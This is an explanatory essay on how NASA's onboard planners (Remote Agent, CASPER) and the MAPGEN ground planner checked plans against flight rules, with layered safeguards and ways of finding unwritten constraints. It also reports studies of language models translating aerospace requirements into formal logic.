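The planner relied on two programs outside Remote Agent, which the team called planning experts, for information its model did not contain. One was the navigation software, which determined the spacecraft's position from pictures of asteroids. The planner first extended its plan far enough to determine when the camera could take pictures. A search rule then called the navigation software, which added floating tokens for the asteroid images to the plan database, along with constraints on their timing. The planner scheduled the images in order of priority and rejected any that were left when the available time ran out. The navigation software also supplied the schedule for thrusting.

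The other expert, the attitude software, determined how long turns would take and whether they were legal, and the planner took its results as given. If the attitude software had wrongly classed a dangerous turn as legal, the planner could have put that turn into a plan that satisfied every constraint in the model. Operators on the ground predicted the available power and sent that limit up with the goals. The soundness result therefore depended on correct inputs from the attitude software and the operators, as well as on a correct model.

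### What people checked on the ground

The planner was the Remote Agent component that made the spacecraft team least comfortable, so the Remote Agent team ran an identical copy on the ground. The copy was connected to a testbed with the spacecraft's navigation and attitude software, and used live telemetry (data sent down by the spacecraft) to reproduce the onboard planning. The team also produced a Predicted Events File, which listed Remote Agent's expected actions and the individual commands it would issue. The file looks much like a command sequence, but its purpose was to help mission control decide when to have specialists for each subsystem on duty.

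The closest equivalent to command review took place during testing. To catch improper commands, engineers for each subsystem read through records of complete runs, and the team ran automated flight-rule checks on those runs. Both steps covered the planned scenarios, including their simulated faults, but people could not use this process to review a plan that the software might produce after an unexpected failure in flight.

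Human review of one such scenario found a problem. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project examined a six-day plan that the team had long used for testing. Remote Agent switched the camera off after each use, which the model allowed, but the project objected to the thermal effects. By then, changing the model required too much retesting, so the team instead kept a simulated fault active throughout the new two-day scenario. The fault made the camera's switch appear to be stuck on, which prevented Remote Agent from switching the camera off even though the planner's model still did not contain the restriction.

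Operators could also stop the experiment at any time with a single command that would disable Remote Agent completely. The spacecraft's fault protection could send the same command. The operations staff rehearsed twice, the second time with the whole two-day scenario.

### The flight of May 1999

The team had expected three weeks, beginning with a 12-hour run in which Remote Agent would only execute a plan prepared on the ground. But on 6 May a fault put the spacecraft into a safe state. The recovery and preparations for an asteroid encounter in July left only one week, so the team skipped the 12-hour run and went straight to the two-day scenario with onboard planning.

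Remote Agent took control on Monday, 17 May. A ground display soon showed the planner backtracking much more than it had in a test the day before, although the engineers believed the conditions were practically identical. They later traced the difference to the file of asteroid goals, which differed between the spacecraft and the testbed. The onboard planner was solving a slightly different problem, and it found a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues see this as evidence that the planner could handle last-minute changes to its goals. The mismatch also exposed a weakness in using a ground copy of the planner for review, since a prediction based on the wrong goals describes a plan that the spacecraft will not follow.

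The scenario then ran smoothly through the simulated camera fault, a new plan, the turns and images, and the start of thrusting. At around 7 a.m. Pacific time on 18 May, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not ended the thrust as expected. Telemetry showed that the software was still running and had not abandoned the plan, but had stopped carrying it out. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team used low-level commands to gather information and then ended the experiment, with about 70 percent of its objectives met.

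By late afternoon, the engineers had found the cause in the executive. Its program ran as several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. In one place, the code lacked a critical section, a stretch that one thread must complete before another can interfere. If two threads reached that place in the wrong order, they would deadlock, each waiting for a signal from the other. This had never happened in ground tests, despite thousands of opportunities.

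The planner correctly included an end to the thrust in the plan, but the executive failed to carry it out. The soundness theorem does not cover this kind of failure. It guarantees that the planner returns only plans for which f gives T, but it assumes that f accurately describes what the executive can execute. On 18 May, the executive could not finish a plan for which f gave T. A flight rule that limited the duration of thrust could have been broken in the same way, even though every plan complied with it.

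The team had concentrated its formal testing on the domain models and tested the executive's core program mainly as a side effect. Earlier in the project, engineers had used a model checker, a tool that systematically explores the possible behaviours of a simplified version of a program. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it found five timing errors between concurrent processes, which the developers agreed testing would have missed. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues recommended using such methods on the planner and executive programs themselves. These programs change little between missions, so several missions could share the cost.

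### Recovery and the second run

In about ten hours overnight, the team wrote a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and a correction for the executive, and tested both on the ground. The project approved the scenario but rejected the correction because it had not been tested enough. The engineers considered a second deadlock within six hours very unlikely, and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if one occurred.

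Jónsson and colleagues write that developing, testing and approving a new sequence of complex activities usually takes several days. With the planner, the team could develop a new scenario in less than an hour. They spent most of the night's testing time running the full six-hour scenario in real time on a flight processor. The planner therefore saved much of the work of writing commands, but the team still ran the whole scenario on the ground before the project let it fly.

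The second run began on the morning of Friday, 21 May. When the ion engine was due to start, a message about its state was lost somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent. Without confirmation that the engine had changed state, Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response. But its record of the engine's state was now wrong, and a plan that starts from a wrong state can satisfy every constraint in the model and still be unsafe. This mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that afternoon. Bernard and colleagues write that the cause of the lost message was never determined, and that regularly resending such messages would have avoided the problem.

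## How CASPER repaired plans on Earth Observing-1 and lower layers rechecked them

While Remote Agent's planner began with an unfinished plan and added to it, CASPER, the planner on EO-1, began with a plan that could break rules and changed it until it broke none. Engineers call this iterative repair. *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair* (Zweben, Davis and colleagues, 1992) describes how NASA had used it earlier to schedule the work of preparing Space Shuttles on the ground.

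### The repair loop

Rabideau, Knight and colleagues, in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*, explain the algorithm that CASPER inherited from ASPEN. The planner lists all the conflicts in the plan and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one conflict.
2. Choose a way to repair it, such as moving, adding or deleting an activity.
3. Fill in the details, such as which activity to move and its new start time.
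4. Make the change, recalculate the timelines and update the list of conflicts.

The loop ends when no conflicts remain or when a time limit passes.

Some conflicts are clashes, such as two activities that together need more power than the spacecraft has. The planner also treats unfinished work as a conflict, such as an observation it has not yet broken down into smaller activities or a parameter without a value. It can therefore start from a bare list of goals, or from yesterday's plan with one new request added.

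For each conflict, the planner identifies the activities that contribute to it. If the plan uses too much power at some moment, every activity running then contributes. If it uses too much recorder space, any earlier recording contributes, because its files are still on the recorder. The planner also calculates where it could move a contributing activity, or where adding a new one would help. A repair may cause a conflict elsewhere in the plan, which the planner adds to its list. At each step, heuristics rank the options and discard some of them. Zweben and colleagues found that heuristics with some knowledge of the constraints can make repair much faster, although using more knowledge takes more computation.

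Deleting an activity resolves many kinds of conflict, so a planner could reach a valid plan by deleting most of the observations. Its heuristics have to steer it away from this. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that CASPER deleted observations to resolve conflicts, but could later restore them if they fitted.

### Repair compared with Remote Agent's search

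When Remote Agent's planner found a contradiction, it went back to an earlier choice. CASPER kept no earlier versions of the plan and no record of failed repairs. This saved memory and time, but CASPER could repeat an unhelpful change and was not guaranteed to try every combination. ASPEN included search methods with backtracking, but the EO-1 team removed them from the flight version. CASPER therefore had no equivalent of Remote Agent's completeness theorem. This difference mattered less in practice because the search rules used on Deep Space 1 had already made Remote Agent's planner incomplete.

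The main advantage of repair is that it lets the planner respond quickly to change. Remote Agent planned in batches, each starting from a prediction of how the previous plan would end. *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) describes how CASPER plans continuously instead. Whenever a goal or a measured state changes, CASPER adds the change to the current plan, projects its effects forward and repairs any conflicts. On EO-1, for example, the instruments often recorded for several seconds longer than planned and used more memory. CASPER then replaced its prediction of free memory with the measured value and checked whether later activities still fitted.

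Measured values can also cause unnecessary repairs. If a device scheduled to turn on at 10:00 turns on slightly early, CASPER adds the measured power draw to the draw it still predicts from 10:00, and may delete later activities to fix a power shortage that does not exist.

Chien and colleagues tested continuous repair in a simulation of a comet lander with random variations, such as slow drilling and failed ovens. When an update caused a conflict, CASPER took 1.1 seconds on average to produce a valid plan, while a planner that started from scratch took 20.1 seconds. These times were measured on a workstation. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues report in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that planning a single observation took about eight minutes on EO-1's processor. To shorten the search, the team fixed many intervals at their longest value, so a heater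 needing 30 to 60 seconds would always get 60. The onboard plans therefore kept some of the margin that operators build into ordinary sequences.

### When repair does not finish in time

In the same simulation, CASPER issued an average of 2.4 invalid commands, compared with 18.0 for the planner that started from scratch. CASPER's invalid commands occurred because the lander kept executing the old plan while CASPER repaired it. Remote Agent's planner released a plan only after it passed the final test, whereas CASPER's plan was always in use and was therefore correct by construction only when CASPER had removed the last conflict.

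CASPER also could not repair activities it had already committed, meaning locked and sent to the executive shortly before they were due to start. In the design from 2000, the lock covered the next several seconds of the plan. It kept CASPER from rescheduling an activity that was already running. If a conflict appeared after the commitment, only a lower layer could stop the activity. This happened in April 2004, when the executive blocked an image analysis after the previous step had apparently failed.

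The EO-1 team tried to leave CASPER enough time. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, CASPER ignored any new goal due to start within 40 minutes.

Memory limited how far ahead CASPER could check its constraints in detail. Planning a full week at that level would have needed about 224 megabytes, and CASPER had 32. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) says CASPER planned about six hours ahead in detail, while Sherwood and colleagues give 24 hours. For the rest of the week, CASPER applied only coarse constraints, such as a limit of one observation per orbit. Later parts of the plan could therefore satisfy those constraints and still contain conflicts that CASPER would find only when it filled in the details.

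### An example: 60 files and room for 63

The 63-file limit in this example is the real limit of EO-1's recorder, but the other numbers are invented. The recorder already contains 60 files, and scientists request an image at minute 100 that will add 5. That would bring the total to 65, so the plan exceeds the limit by 2 files from minute 100 onwards.

The contributors are the new recording and the earlier ones that left the 60 files. The earlier recordings have already happened, so CASPER cannot move or delete them. Shifting the new recording by a few minutes would not help either, because the satellite passes over the target at a fixed time. CASPER can either free space before minute 100 or drop the new recording.

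Suppose a ground station is in view from minute 50 to minute 60. CASPER adds an activity that clears the recorder at minute 60. This causes a new conflict, because the model requires a downlink of the stored images before they can be cleared. CASPER repairs it by adding a downlink from minute 50 to minute 60. The downlink needs the transmitter to be on, so CASPER also adds an activity to switch it on. Clearing the recorder reduces the count from 60 to 0, and the new recording raises it to 5. The plan then has no remaining conflicts.

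If no ground station comes into view before minute 100, CASPER cannot downlink and has to drop the recording or wait for another pass over the target. It could also have dropped the recording in the first case, if its heuristics had favoured deletion. Both plans respect the 63-file limit, but only one contains the image the scientists wanted. A human reviewer could object to the missing image, even though no flight rule forbids leaving it out.

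### From the plan to the hardware

Suppose CASPER has chosen the plan with the downlink. Just before minute 100, it commits the recording and sends it to EO-1's executive, the Spacecraft Command Language (SCL). SCL runs the activity's script, which first reads the current number of files from a telemetry database. If the downlink failed and the recorder still holds 60 files, the script calculates that the recording would bring the total to 65 and does not start it. The plan was valid when CASPER made it, but it assumed that the downlink would succeed.

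Besides checking each command's prerequisites, arrival and effect, SCL verified that the satellite had enough power and battery charge before it sent a command. It could not run all of these checks in flight because telemetry arrived at varying rates and the processor was slow, so waiting for a check could delay a command. Sherwood and colleagues report that these delays caused instruments to come on late and stay on too long. The team reduced the number of safety constraints in SCL, EO-1's second layer of checking, and left out several checks for time-critical commands. JPL acknowledges that without those checks, SCL issued commands much as an ordinary stored sequence would.

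SCL sent each command through a software bridge that translated it into the form the flight software expected. Every command from CASPER and SCL took this route, so operators could cut off the autonomy software at a single point. As a further precaution, the team ran CASPER and SCL on the recorder's processor instead of the satellite's main one.

The last layer was the flight software, which included fault protection. If commands drained power to an unsafe level, for example, fault protection would shut down non-essential equipment, including the instruments, and turn the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible. The flight software predated CASPER, so its limits did not come from CASPER's model.

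### Safeguards against two hazards

Before the flight, specialists for each part of the satellite listed the ways in which the new software could cause harm, and the team assigned safeguards to each layer. Cichy and colleagues publish the results for two hazards:

| Layer | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Find the turn-off command for each turn-on command and verify that they are close enough together | Verify the satellite's orientation whenever the instrument covers are open |
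| CASPER | Plan the turn-on and turn-off as parts of one activity, within the maximum separation | Plan manoeuvres only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Monitor the time on and send a turn-off command if it is too long | Prevent manoeuvre scripts from running while the covers are open |
| Fault protection | Shut down the instrument if it stays on too long | Put the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

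For overheating, the first two safeguards compare planned times, while the other two respond to how long the instrument has actually been on. If the turn-off command gets lost on its way to the instrument, SCL can detect that the instrument is still on and send the command again. If SCL has crashed, fault protection can shut the instrument down. Neither a planner nor a review before uplink can protect against this kind of failure, because the plan is valid and has the turn-off command in the right place.

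The layers enforce different rules to protect against exposure to the Sun. CASPER and SCL forbid any manoeuvre with open covers, even one that stays well away from the Sun. Fault protection responds only when the covers are open and the satellite points near the Sun. A manoeuvre with open covers could therefore violate the flight rule without triggering fault protection. Fault protection thus allows manoeuvres that don't risk this exposure, but it does not recheck every rule in CASPER's model.

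The operations safeguards in the table check planned commands and states, and CASPER's safeguards make much the same checks during planning. A planner is well suited to these two hazards because it can easily represent times, orientations and cover positions on timelines.

### Checks generated from CASPER's model

The team did not write all of SCL's checks by hand. It used a code generator to translate certain constraints in CASPER's model into SCL scripts. Cichy and colleagues list three kinds:

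- If an activity uses a resource, the script checks that enough of it is available.
- If an activity requires a state, the script verifies the state before the activity starts.
- If activities must follow one another, the script runs them in that order.

The generated script for calibrating Hyperion uses the last two. It allows five seconds to verify the states of the recorder and the instrument cover, then starts the instrument, waits for the length of the calibration and stops it. The generator also produced the file check in the example above. It turned the recording's reservation of new files into a test in SCL's script that the stored and new files total no more than 63.

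Generated checks keep the planner and the executive consistent. If engineers wrote the two sets of rules separately, they might update a limit in one and forget the other, and SCL would then block activities that were valid under CASPER's rules. Sherwood and colleagues accept that a single shared model would have been easier to validate than EO-1's two models, though separate models let them describe procedures and constraints in different ways.

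A mistake in CASPER's model would carry over into the generated check, as with the puzzling cover condition for Hyperion calibrations. This second check is useful because it uses newer information about the spacecraft, so it can catch differences between the predicted and actual states.

### The handover of 2003 and 2004

The team introduced the software one part at a time. In March 2003 it tested the onboard detection of clouds in images, and in May it tested SCL, including a calibration of Hyperion. In July it ran a copy of CASPER on the ground and sent the plans up for SCL to execute, to test whether the satellite could carry them out while people could still look at them before uplink. On 29 October 2003 CASPER commanded the satellite from on board for the first time. It opened and closed the Hyperion covers, ran a calibration and scheduled a downlink. Its first attempt at an image, in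 November, ended in a processor reset, and the next attempt succeeded on 8 January 2004.

The formal validation consisted of 20 experiments, five each of four kinds: taking an image, sending data to Earth, deciding on board which data to keep, and choosing a new target after analysing an image. The team supervised the experiments closely and completed the last on 14 May 2004. Before each experiment, they ran the scenario several times on a ground testbed and checked that CASPER produced a plan without conflicts and that SCL's commands were safe and on time. Afterwards, they compared the flight records with those from the testbed. They also restarted the recorder's processor with its original software after each early test.

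Chien and colleagues list a 100-hour run of the software in September 2004. EO-1 adopted it as its primary operations system that November and ran it around the clock from January 2005. It remained part of the mission's operations until 2017.

### What changed for the ground team

Before the handover, planners usually chose EO-1's targets 7 to 14 days ahead, and the operations team built a detailed command sequence for those targets. Afterwards, the team sent up goals, and CASPER and SCL produced the commands. Schedules also became easier to change. When equipment failures disabled two ground stations that normally handled more than half of the satellite's contacts, the team could build new schedules within hours.

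An observation of Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, illustrates the faster response. EO-1 took an image at 13:40 GMT on 7 May 2004, and by 14:47 the onboard analysis had detected increased heat. By 15:03 CASPER had scheduled a second image and dropped an observation of another volcano, Stromboli, to make room. The first summary reached the ground at 15:58, and the satellite took the second image at 20:10. Nobody could have reviewed the change before CASPER made it. But CASPER could only retarget to scenes that the team had already chosen and uploaded, so people could review the possible responses in advance.

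The ground team also kept several tasks that were hard to move on board. It calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and how it should point, and uploaded the results as a table. It managed the momentum of the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite, because EO-1 had three wheels instead of the usual four and this complicated the procedure. Planners still scheduled activities weekly and uploaded a daily file of goals and ground contacts. Operators could also command the satellite directly.

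Some review moved to after CASPER had made a repair. Its telemetry recorded each repair, including the type of conflict, the method and the activity that changed. Tran and colleagues designed the telemetry so that engineers could replay the planner's decisions on a testbed. The telemetry packet had room for only 248 bytes, so it omitted the alternatives that CASPER had considered. To find out why CASPER had chosen a particular repair, engineers had to download its log files separately.

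By August 2005, after the validation experiments, the software had taken about 2,700 more images, carried out 1,000 more downlinks and changed targets 300 more times based on its own analysis. JPL counted about 25 anomalies by July of that year, four of which caused the mission to lose images. JPL also reports a hundredfold increase in science return per unit of data sent to Earth. That figure compares 837 megabytes of selected results with 97,350 megabytes of original data, so it measures how much transmission the satellite saved, not how many discoveries scientists made.

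Published figures for the savings differ. JPL reports that annual operations costs fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and attributes about $1 million of the reduction to the onboard software. Sherwood and colleagues report that annual labour costs fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million, and credit the onboard software and ground automation together. Both attribute the savings mainly to the team no longer having to prepare detailed command sequences. Neither separates the cost of writing those sequences from the cost of checking them, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from reduced command review.

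## Finding the rules, including those nobody wrote down

CASPER could enforce a rule only if an engineer had put it in the model. EO-1 had been flying for about three years when the team built that model, so the team could question operators and read records. But no single document contained everything the operators knew.

### Collecting the rules for EO-1

Cichy and colleagues worked one goal at a time, starting with simple ones, such as calibrating an instrument, and moving on to images, downlinks and pointing as they gained experience. For each goal, they first listed the activities it needed, mostly from reports on earlier science requests. Those reports showed, for example, that operators calibrated the instruments before and after every image.

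The team then took the constraints on these activities, including the 19-minute and 60-minute limits on the instruments, from EO-1's formal operations document. The operations team provided spreadsheets for the timing between activities. These often gave the start of a downlink activity relative to when a ground station acquires or loses the satellite's signal. A modeller can copy such an entry almost directly as a bound on the difference between two times.

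The team also read the list of fault monitors, the onboard checks that compare a measurement with a threshold and respond when it is crossed. These monitors are not flight rules, but the team reasoned that acceptable operations should never trigger them. Each threshold therefore marks a state that plans should avoid, even if no flight rule covers it. However, a plan that triggers no monitor can still cause harm that nobody thought to monitor.

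EO-1's engineers and operators went through the draft model in tabletop reviews to find wrong parameters and assumptions. In a separate review, the subsystem specialists listed hazards, and the team implemented every safeguard against them that took reasonable effort, according to Tran and colleagues. An engineer in a tabletop review can easily see that a limit should be 19 minutes, not 29, but may not notice that a limit is missing. Listing hazards is better for finding missing rules because the specialists start from the possible damage rather than from the model.

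Reviewers also need to know which rules the software enforces outside the model, such as Remote Agent's rules for legal turns, or they may conclude that a rule is missing. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes a ground planner for Mars Express, a European orbiter. The orbiter's maintenance windows must be two to five orbits apart, but this rule is in a specialised solver's code, not in the domain model.

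### Comparing CASPER's sequences with past ones

The team's most productive check for unstated rules was probably to have CASPER generate command sequences for old science requests and compare them with the sequences the ground team had sent for those requests. If CASPER put two commands in a different order, the model might lack a constraint on one or both of them.

Suppose the ground team had always opened Hyperion's cover before putting the recorder into record mode, while CASPER did the reverse, and no document required either order. The modeller would ask an operator, who might explain that the cover's motor had once disturbed the recorder, in which case the model needs a new constraint. Or the operator might say that whoever wrote the first sequence happened to choose that order. If nobody remembers the reason, the modeller can keep the old order without much harm, but later engineers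 will not know when they can safely drop it.

The team also had telemetry from those old sequences. They could align it with the commands to see when each state had actually changed, then correct the timing in the model. They could play the recorded effects back to a ground copy of the software, as if the satellite were responding to the software's commands. Operations staff from several areas reviewed the comparisons, and after several rounds of corrections the team had a consistent model.

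This method can reveal a missing constraint only if CASPER's sequence breaks it. If CASPER happens to produce the same order as the ground team, the gap in the model remains undetected.

The method also misses constraints that past operations never came close to violating. Suppose Hyperion did need a 30-minute break between uses, as in the earlier example, but operators had always left at least an hour between images. CASPER would leave similar gaps if it received the same requests. The missing rule would matter only when the satellite itself picked a new target and scheduled a second image soon after the first.

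One limit can also hide another. EO-1 usually took five images between downlinks because five filled the recorder, so the records could not show whether a sixth would have caused some other problem, such as overheating. Cichy and colleagues did not consider the comparison sufficient, and also tested the software in simulated situations that the satellite had never encountered.

### Habits, quirks and promises

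A tacit constraint is a restriction that operators follow but that isn't written in any rule document. People often notice one only when they see a plan that breaks it, as when the Deep Space 1 project objected to Remote Agent switching the camera off after each use.

Some unwritten constraints are habits that keep a spacecraft away from untested states. Before each image, EO-1 turned to the target and adjusted its reaction wheels, and afterwards it turned back to face the Earth directly below. Cichy and colleagues present this as the usual pattern of operations, not as a rule. To save time, a planner could skip the turn back between two neighbouring targets. Each command might be legal, but nobody would have tried that sequence on the satellite.

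Turning every habit into a hard constraint can also make a planner delete safe activities. CASPER's model allowed EO-1's transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off, as it does in any routine ground contact. In January 2005, operators switched the transceiver on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The next planned contact also began by switching it on, so CASPER found a conflict and deleted that contact. The team removed the constraint after deciding that it did not protect the satellite.

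The quirks of individual units are another source of tacit constraints. Many spacecraft components are one of a kind, and their behaviour is hard to characterise. The voltage and current readings from EO-1's transceiver were valid only when it was powered on. An early version of SCL's model required correct readings before the transceiver could be powered on, so SCL blocked a downlink in July 2004. An engineer who had worked with the transceiver might have known about the readings, but would have had no particular reason to write it down as an operating rule.

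Designers also make promises about how people will use a spacecraft, which greatly reduce the number of situations the planner has to handle. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Perseverance. Planning the heating for drives becomes much simpler if the team promises never to drive blind (without using the cameras to check the way ahead) at midnight. The designers also relied on most cameras being used in daylight.

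A promise like this works as long as the people who choose the goals know about it. A scientist who joins the mission years later might ask for a midnight drive without knowing that the designers never prepared for one. A modeller would find no midnight drives in past sequences, but couldn't tell from them whether that was due to a promise or a coincidence. The modeller has to ask the designers, and can then add the promise to the model as a hard constraint.

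Even written rules often remain with people. When Perseverance landed, software checked only about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules.

### What operators corrected in MAPGEN

Operators also have preferences they cannot fully state until they see a plan. NASA learned much about these from MAPGEN, a ground planner for the Mars Exploration Rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how operators used the planner and where it fell short.

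For each Martian day, the ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data and prepare new commands. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could carry out. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to turn these requests into a plan that obeyed the flight rules and resource limits. The operator then had to defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists.

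MAPGEN's model contained the lasting rules, such as the ban on moving the arm while the rover was driving. Other constraints changed from day to day. For example, scientists might want several measurements of how clear the atmosphere was, each at least 30 minutes after the last. The team entered these daily constraints with a separate tool, the Constraint Editor. According to NASA Ames' *Interactive Planning Tools*, users created thousands of them a day, and the tool met its target of cutting the time this took from over an hour to under ten minutes. Its developers studied how people worked and let them add constraints as the plan took shape, instead of requiring them all at the start.

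MAPGEN had a "plan all" command that built a complete plan automatically. Its plans were nearly optimal by its own measure, the number of observations, but operators rarely used the command. The plans had no intuitive structure, so operators had trouble explaining them at the approval meeting. The plans also often did poorly on preferences that were not in the model.

Operators instead added a few observations at a time with "plan selected goals", or chose an approximate time for a single activity and let MAPGEN find the nearest valid time. They also dragged activities to new times. MAPGEN kept each move within the range that the constraints allowed and shifted dependent activities to match. To reverse the order of two activities that could not overlap, operators could use a "super-move", which temporarily lifted the order that the planner had chosen. Operators could also remove activities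 from the plan and set them aside.

These corrections let operators apply knowledge that the team had found infeasible to encode in full, such as which observations would be least painful to cut, what pattern of resource use was acceptable over a day, and how hard a plan would be to turn into command sequences.

MAPGEN could not represent some preferences that were easy to state. A scientist could require three atmospheric images to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Operators could approximate this by repeatedly tightening and relaxing the hard constraints, but that took too long. A richer modelling language solves this problem. The Mars Express planner, for example, had a soft constraint that the windows for sending commands should be as regular as possible, about 20 hours apart. But a richer language does not help when scientists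 cannot decide which observation to give up until they see what else is in the plan.

To preserve operators' choices, MAPGEN kept later versions of the plan as close as possible to the current one. This protected a correction within that day's plan but did not add the reason for it to the model.

Operators also had trouble finding out why MAPGEN rejected a change. The software could list a set of conflicting constraints, but during planning the list could contain hundreds. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten these lists to about a tenth of their length. Clear explanations also matter for collecting rules, because an operator can hardly report that a constraint is wrong without knowing which one blocked the change.

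Despite these shortcomings, NASA used MAPGEN every day for years, and Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from it influenced the planning tool for the next rover. Mission managers estimated that the planning system increased the mission's science return by 20 percent. Because people adjusted MAPGEN's plans every day, that estimate supports combining software with operators more than it supports full automation.

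Operators cannot adjust an onboard planner's final plan in this way, so Perseverance's users have to state their intentions beforehand. Hazelrig and colleagues found that users already knew what they wanted, but that it was difficult to get them "to be upfront about it".

Users can also state more than they need. When Perseverance's ground software combined the permitted times of several activities, it at first kept only the times that suited all of them, to avoid breaking any promise to a science team. The teams found this too strict and preferred a looser method that was easier to use and should still work 99 percent of the time.

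### Extracting constraints from documents

Many space operations still depend on people reading documents, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026). Language models could take over part of this work. In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested them on translating 79 requirements for a satellite's Sun-finding software into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, at the next step or eventually. These software requirements are not flight rules, but they contain similar conditions, time limits and responses.

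Experts wrote reference translations for 76 of the requirements and judged the other three too general to translate. When the researchers simply asked the language model GPT-4o for translations, 27 were correct. Their full method, AeroReq2LTL, translated 67 correctly and 9 incorrectly, and it also produced formulas for the three general requirements. Its precision was therefore 85 percent (67 of 79 formulas were correct) and its recall was 88 percent (67 of 76 requirements were translated correctly).

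The method supplies information that is missing from the requirement sentences. It uses the document's tables of signal names to build a dictionary that links technical phrases to software variables, and aerospace engineers check and refine the links. The language model then rewrites each requirement in a template with separate fields for the operating mode, condition, timing and action, and fixed rules convert the template into logic. Without the dictionary, the number of correct translations fell from 67 to 53, and without the templates it fell to 41.

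Timing requirements are hard to translate into formulas. For example, one requires the navigation computer to switch immediately to the star tracker if a satellite-navigation signal is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode. An older translation tool left out the 12.8 seconds and turned "immediately" into "eventually", so its formula would have allowed a delay of any length.

People can overlook such errors too. Another condition in Ma and colleagues' paper is that the satellite's turn rates must stay low for 44.8 seconds. The paper gives the translation as a count above 44.8 in the text but as a count of at most 44.8 in an illustration.

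A complete spacecraft system often has over 1,000 such requirements. At the same recall, about 120 of every 1,000 would lack a correct formula, and engineers would have to check every requirement to find them. The language models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better, but they would still need the tables and the engineers' knowledge of what each signal means.

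Somewhat newer models scored higher on a different task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo and Chrpa (2026) had six models translate video game testers' informal goals into a standard planning language. All six were correct more than 92 percent of the time, and the best reached 96 percent. But a goal is easier to check than a constraint. A wrongly translated goal usually produces a plan that is visibly different from what the user wanted, while a missing constraint may have no effect until a plan breaks it, perhaps months later.

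*Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a way to extract rules from instruction documents. A language model first marks every passage that requires, recommends, forbids or permits something, and copies its exact wording. In later steps, it separates obligations that the document bundles together, deals with rules that nobody could judge or carry out, and looks for duplicates and conflicts. An ordinary program then checks for rules without a basis in the text and for passages that no rule covers. This kind of check could help with a written rule book, but it would miss tacit constraints because it relies on the document's text.

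### Learning constraints from examples and corrections

A program can also look for constraints in past plans, but it may mistake a coincidence for a rule. Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues studied this problem on puzzles and scheduling tasks in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025). Their program received five valid solutions to each problem and looked for patterns that all five shared. If the numbers on the diagonal happened to be all different in every example Sudoku, the program could conclude that they always had to be.

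The researchers then added a step that tests suspected rules. The program constructs a solution that breaks one and submits it to be checked. If the solution is valid, the program lowers the confidence assigned to the rule and may eventually discard it or try a narrower version. The table shows how this step changed the share of valid solutions that the learned model accepted.

| Problem | Accepted without this step | Accepted with this step | Total questions with this step |
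|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 82% | 100% | 808 |
| Football scheduling | 71% | 100% | 251 |
| Exam timetables | 64% | 100% | 172 |
| Allocating virtual machines | 39% | 100% | 351 |
| Nurse rosters | 33% | 100% | 275 |

Balafas and colleagues estimated these shares from samples of 100 solutions. In the same tests, the learned models generated no invalid solutions, even without the extra step. The errors therefore made the models too strict, which on a spacecraft would mean lost observations but no broken rules.

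That result assumes that the program's terms can express all the true constraints. If a flight rule depends on a detector's temperature and the model has no variable for temperature, the program cannot learn the rule from any number of examples. It could then accept a plan that damages the detector.

Operators' corrections are more useful when they come with a reason. Balafas and colleagues describe an earlier system, LLMACQ, in which a small language model reads a user's explanation of what is wrong with a solution and identifies the constraint it breaks. LLMACQ needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than an older method. If an operator in MAPGEN dragged an activity to a later time without giving a reason, a program would have to guess whether the operator was avoiding a hazard, following a scientist's preference or making the plan easier to explain.

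Asking operators questions also works less well for a spacecraft than for a puzzle. To find out whether a habit is a real constraint, the program has to propose a plan that breaks the habit and ask operators whether it is safe. If the habit has always kept the spacecraft out of the state the plan would put it in, the operators may not know.

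## What goes wrong when the model is incomplete or mistaken

A plan can satisfy its model and still be wrong for several reasons. The 19-minute limit on EO-1's Hyperion imager illustrates them:

- The rule is missing. The model has no limit, and CASPER schedules 25 minutes.
- The rule is wrong. Someone typed 29 instead of 19.
- The rule is too strict. Someone typed 9, and CASPER deletes longer observations that would have been safe.
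- The assumed state is wrong. CASPER's data show Hyperion as off when it has already been on for ten minutes.
- The model is too coarse. CASPER places the turn-off exactly 19 minutes after the turn-on, but the command reaches the instrument several seconds late.

A missing rule can let the planner damage the spacecraft, while a rule that is too strict usually makes the planner miss observations or contacts. The other types of failure can have either effect, and a real anomaly may fit more than one type.

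### How often EO-1's model was at fault

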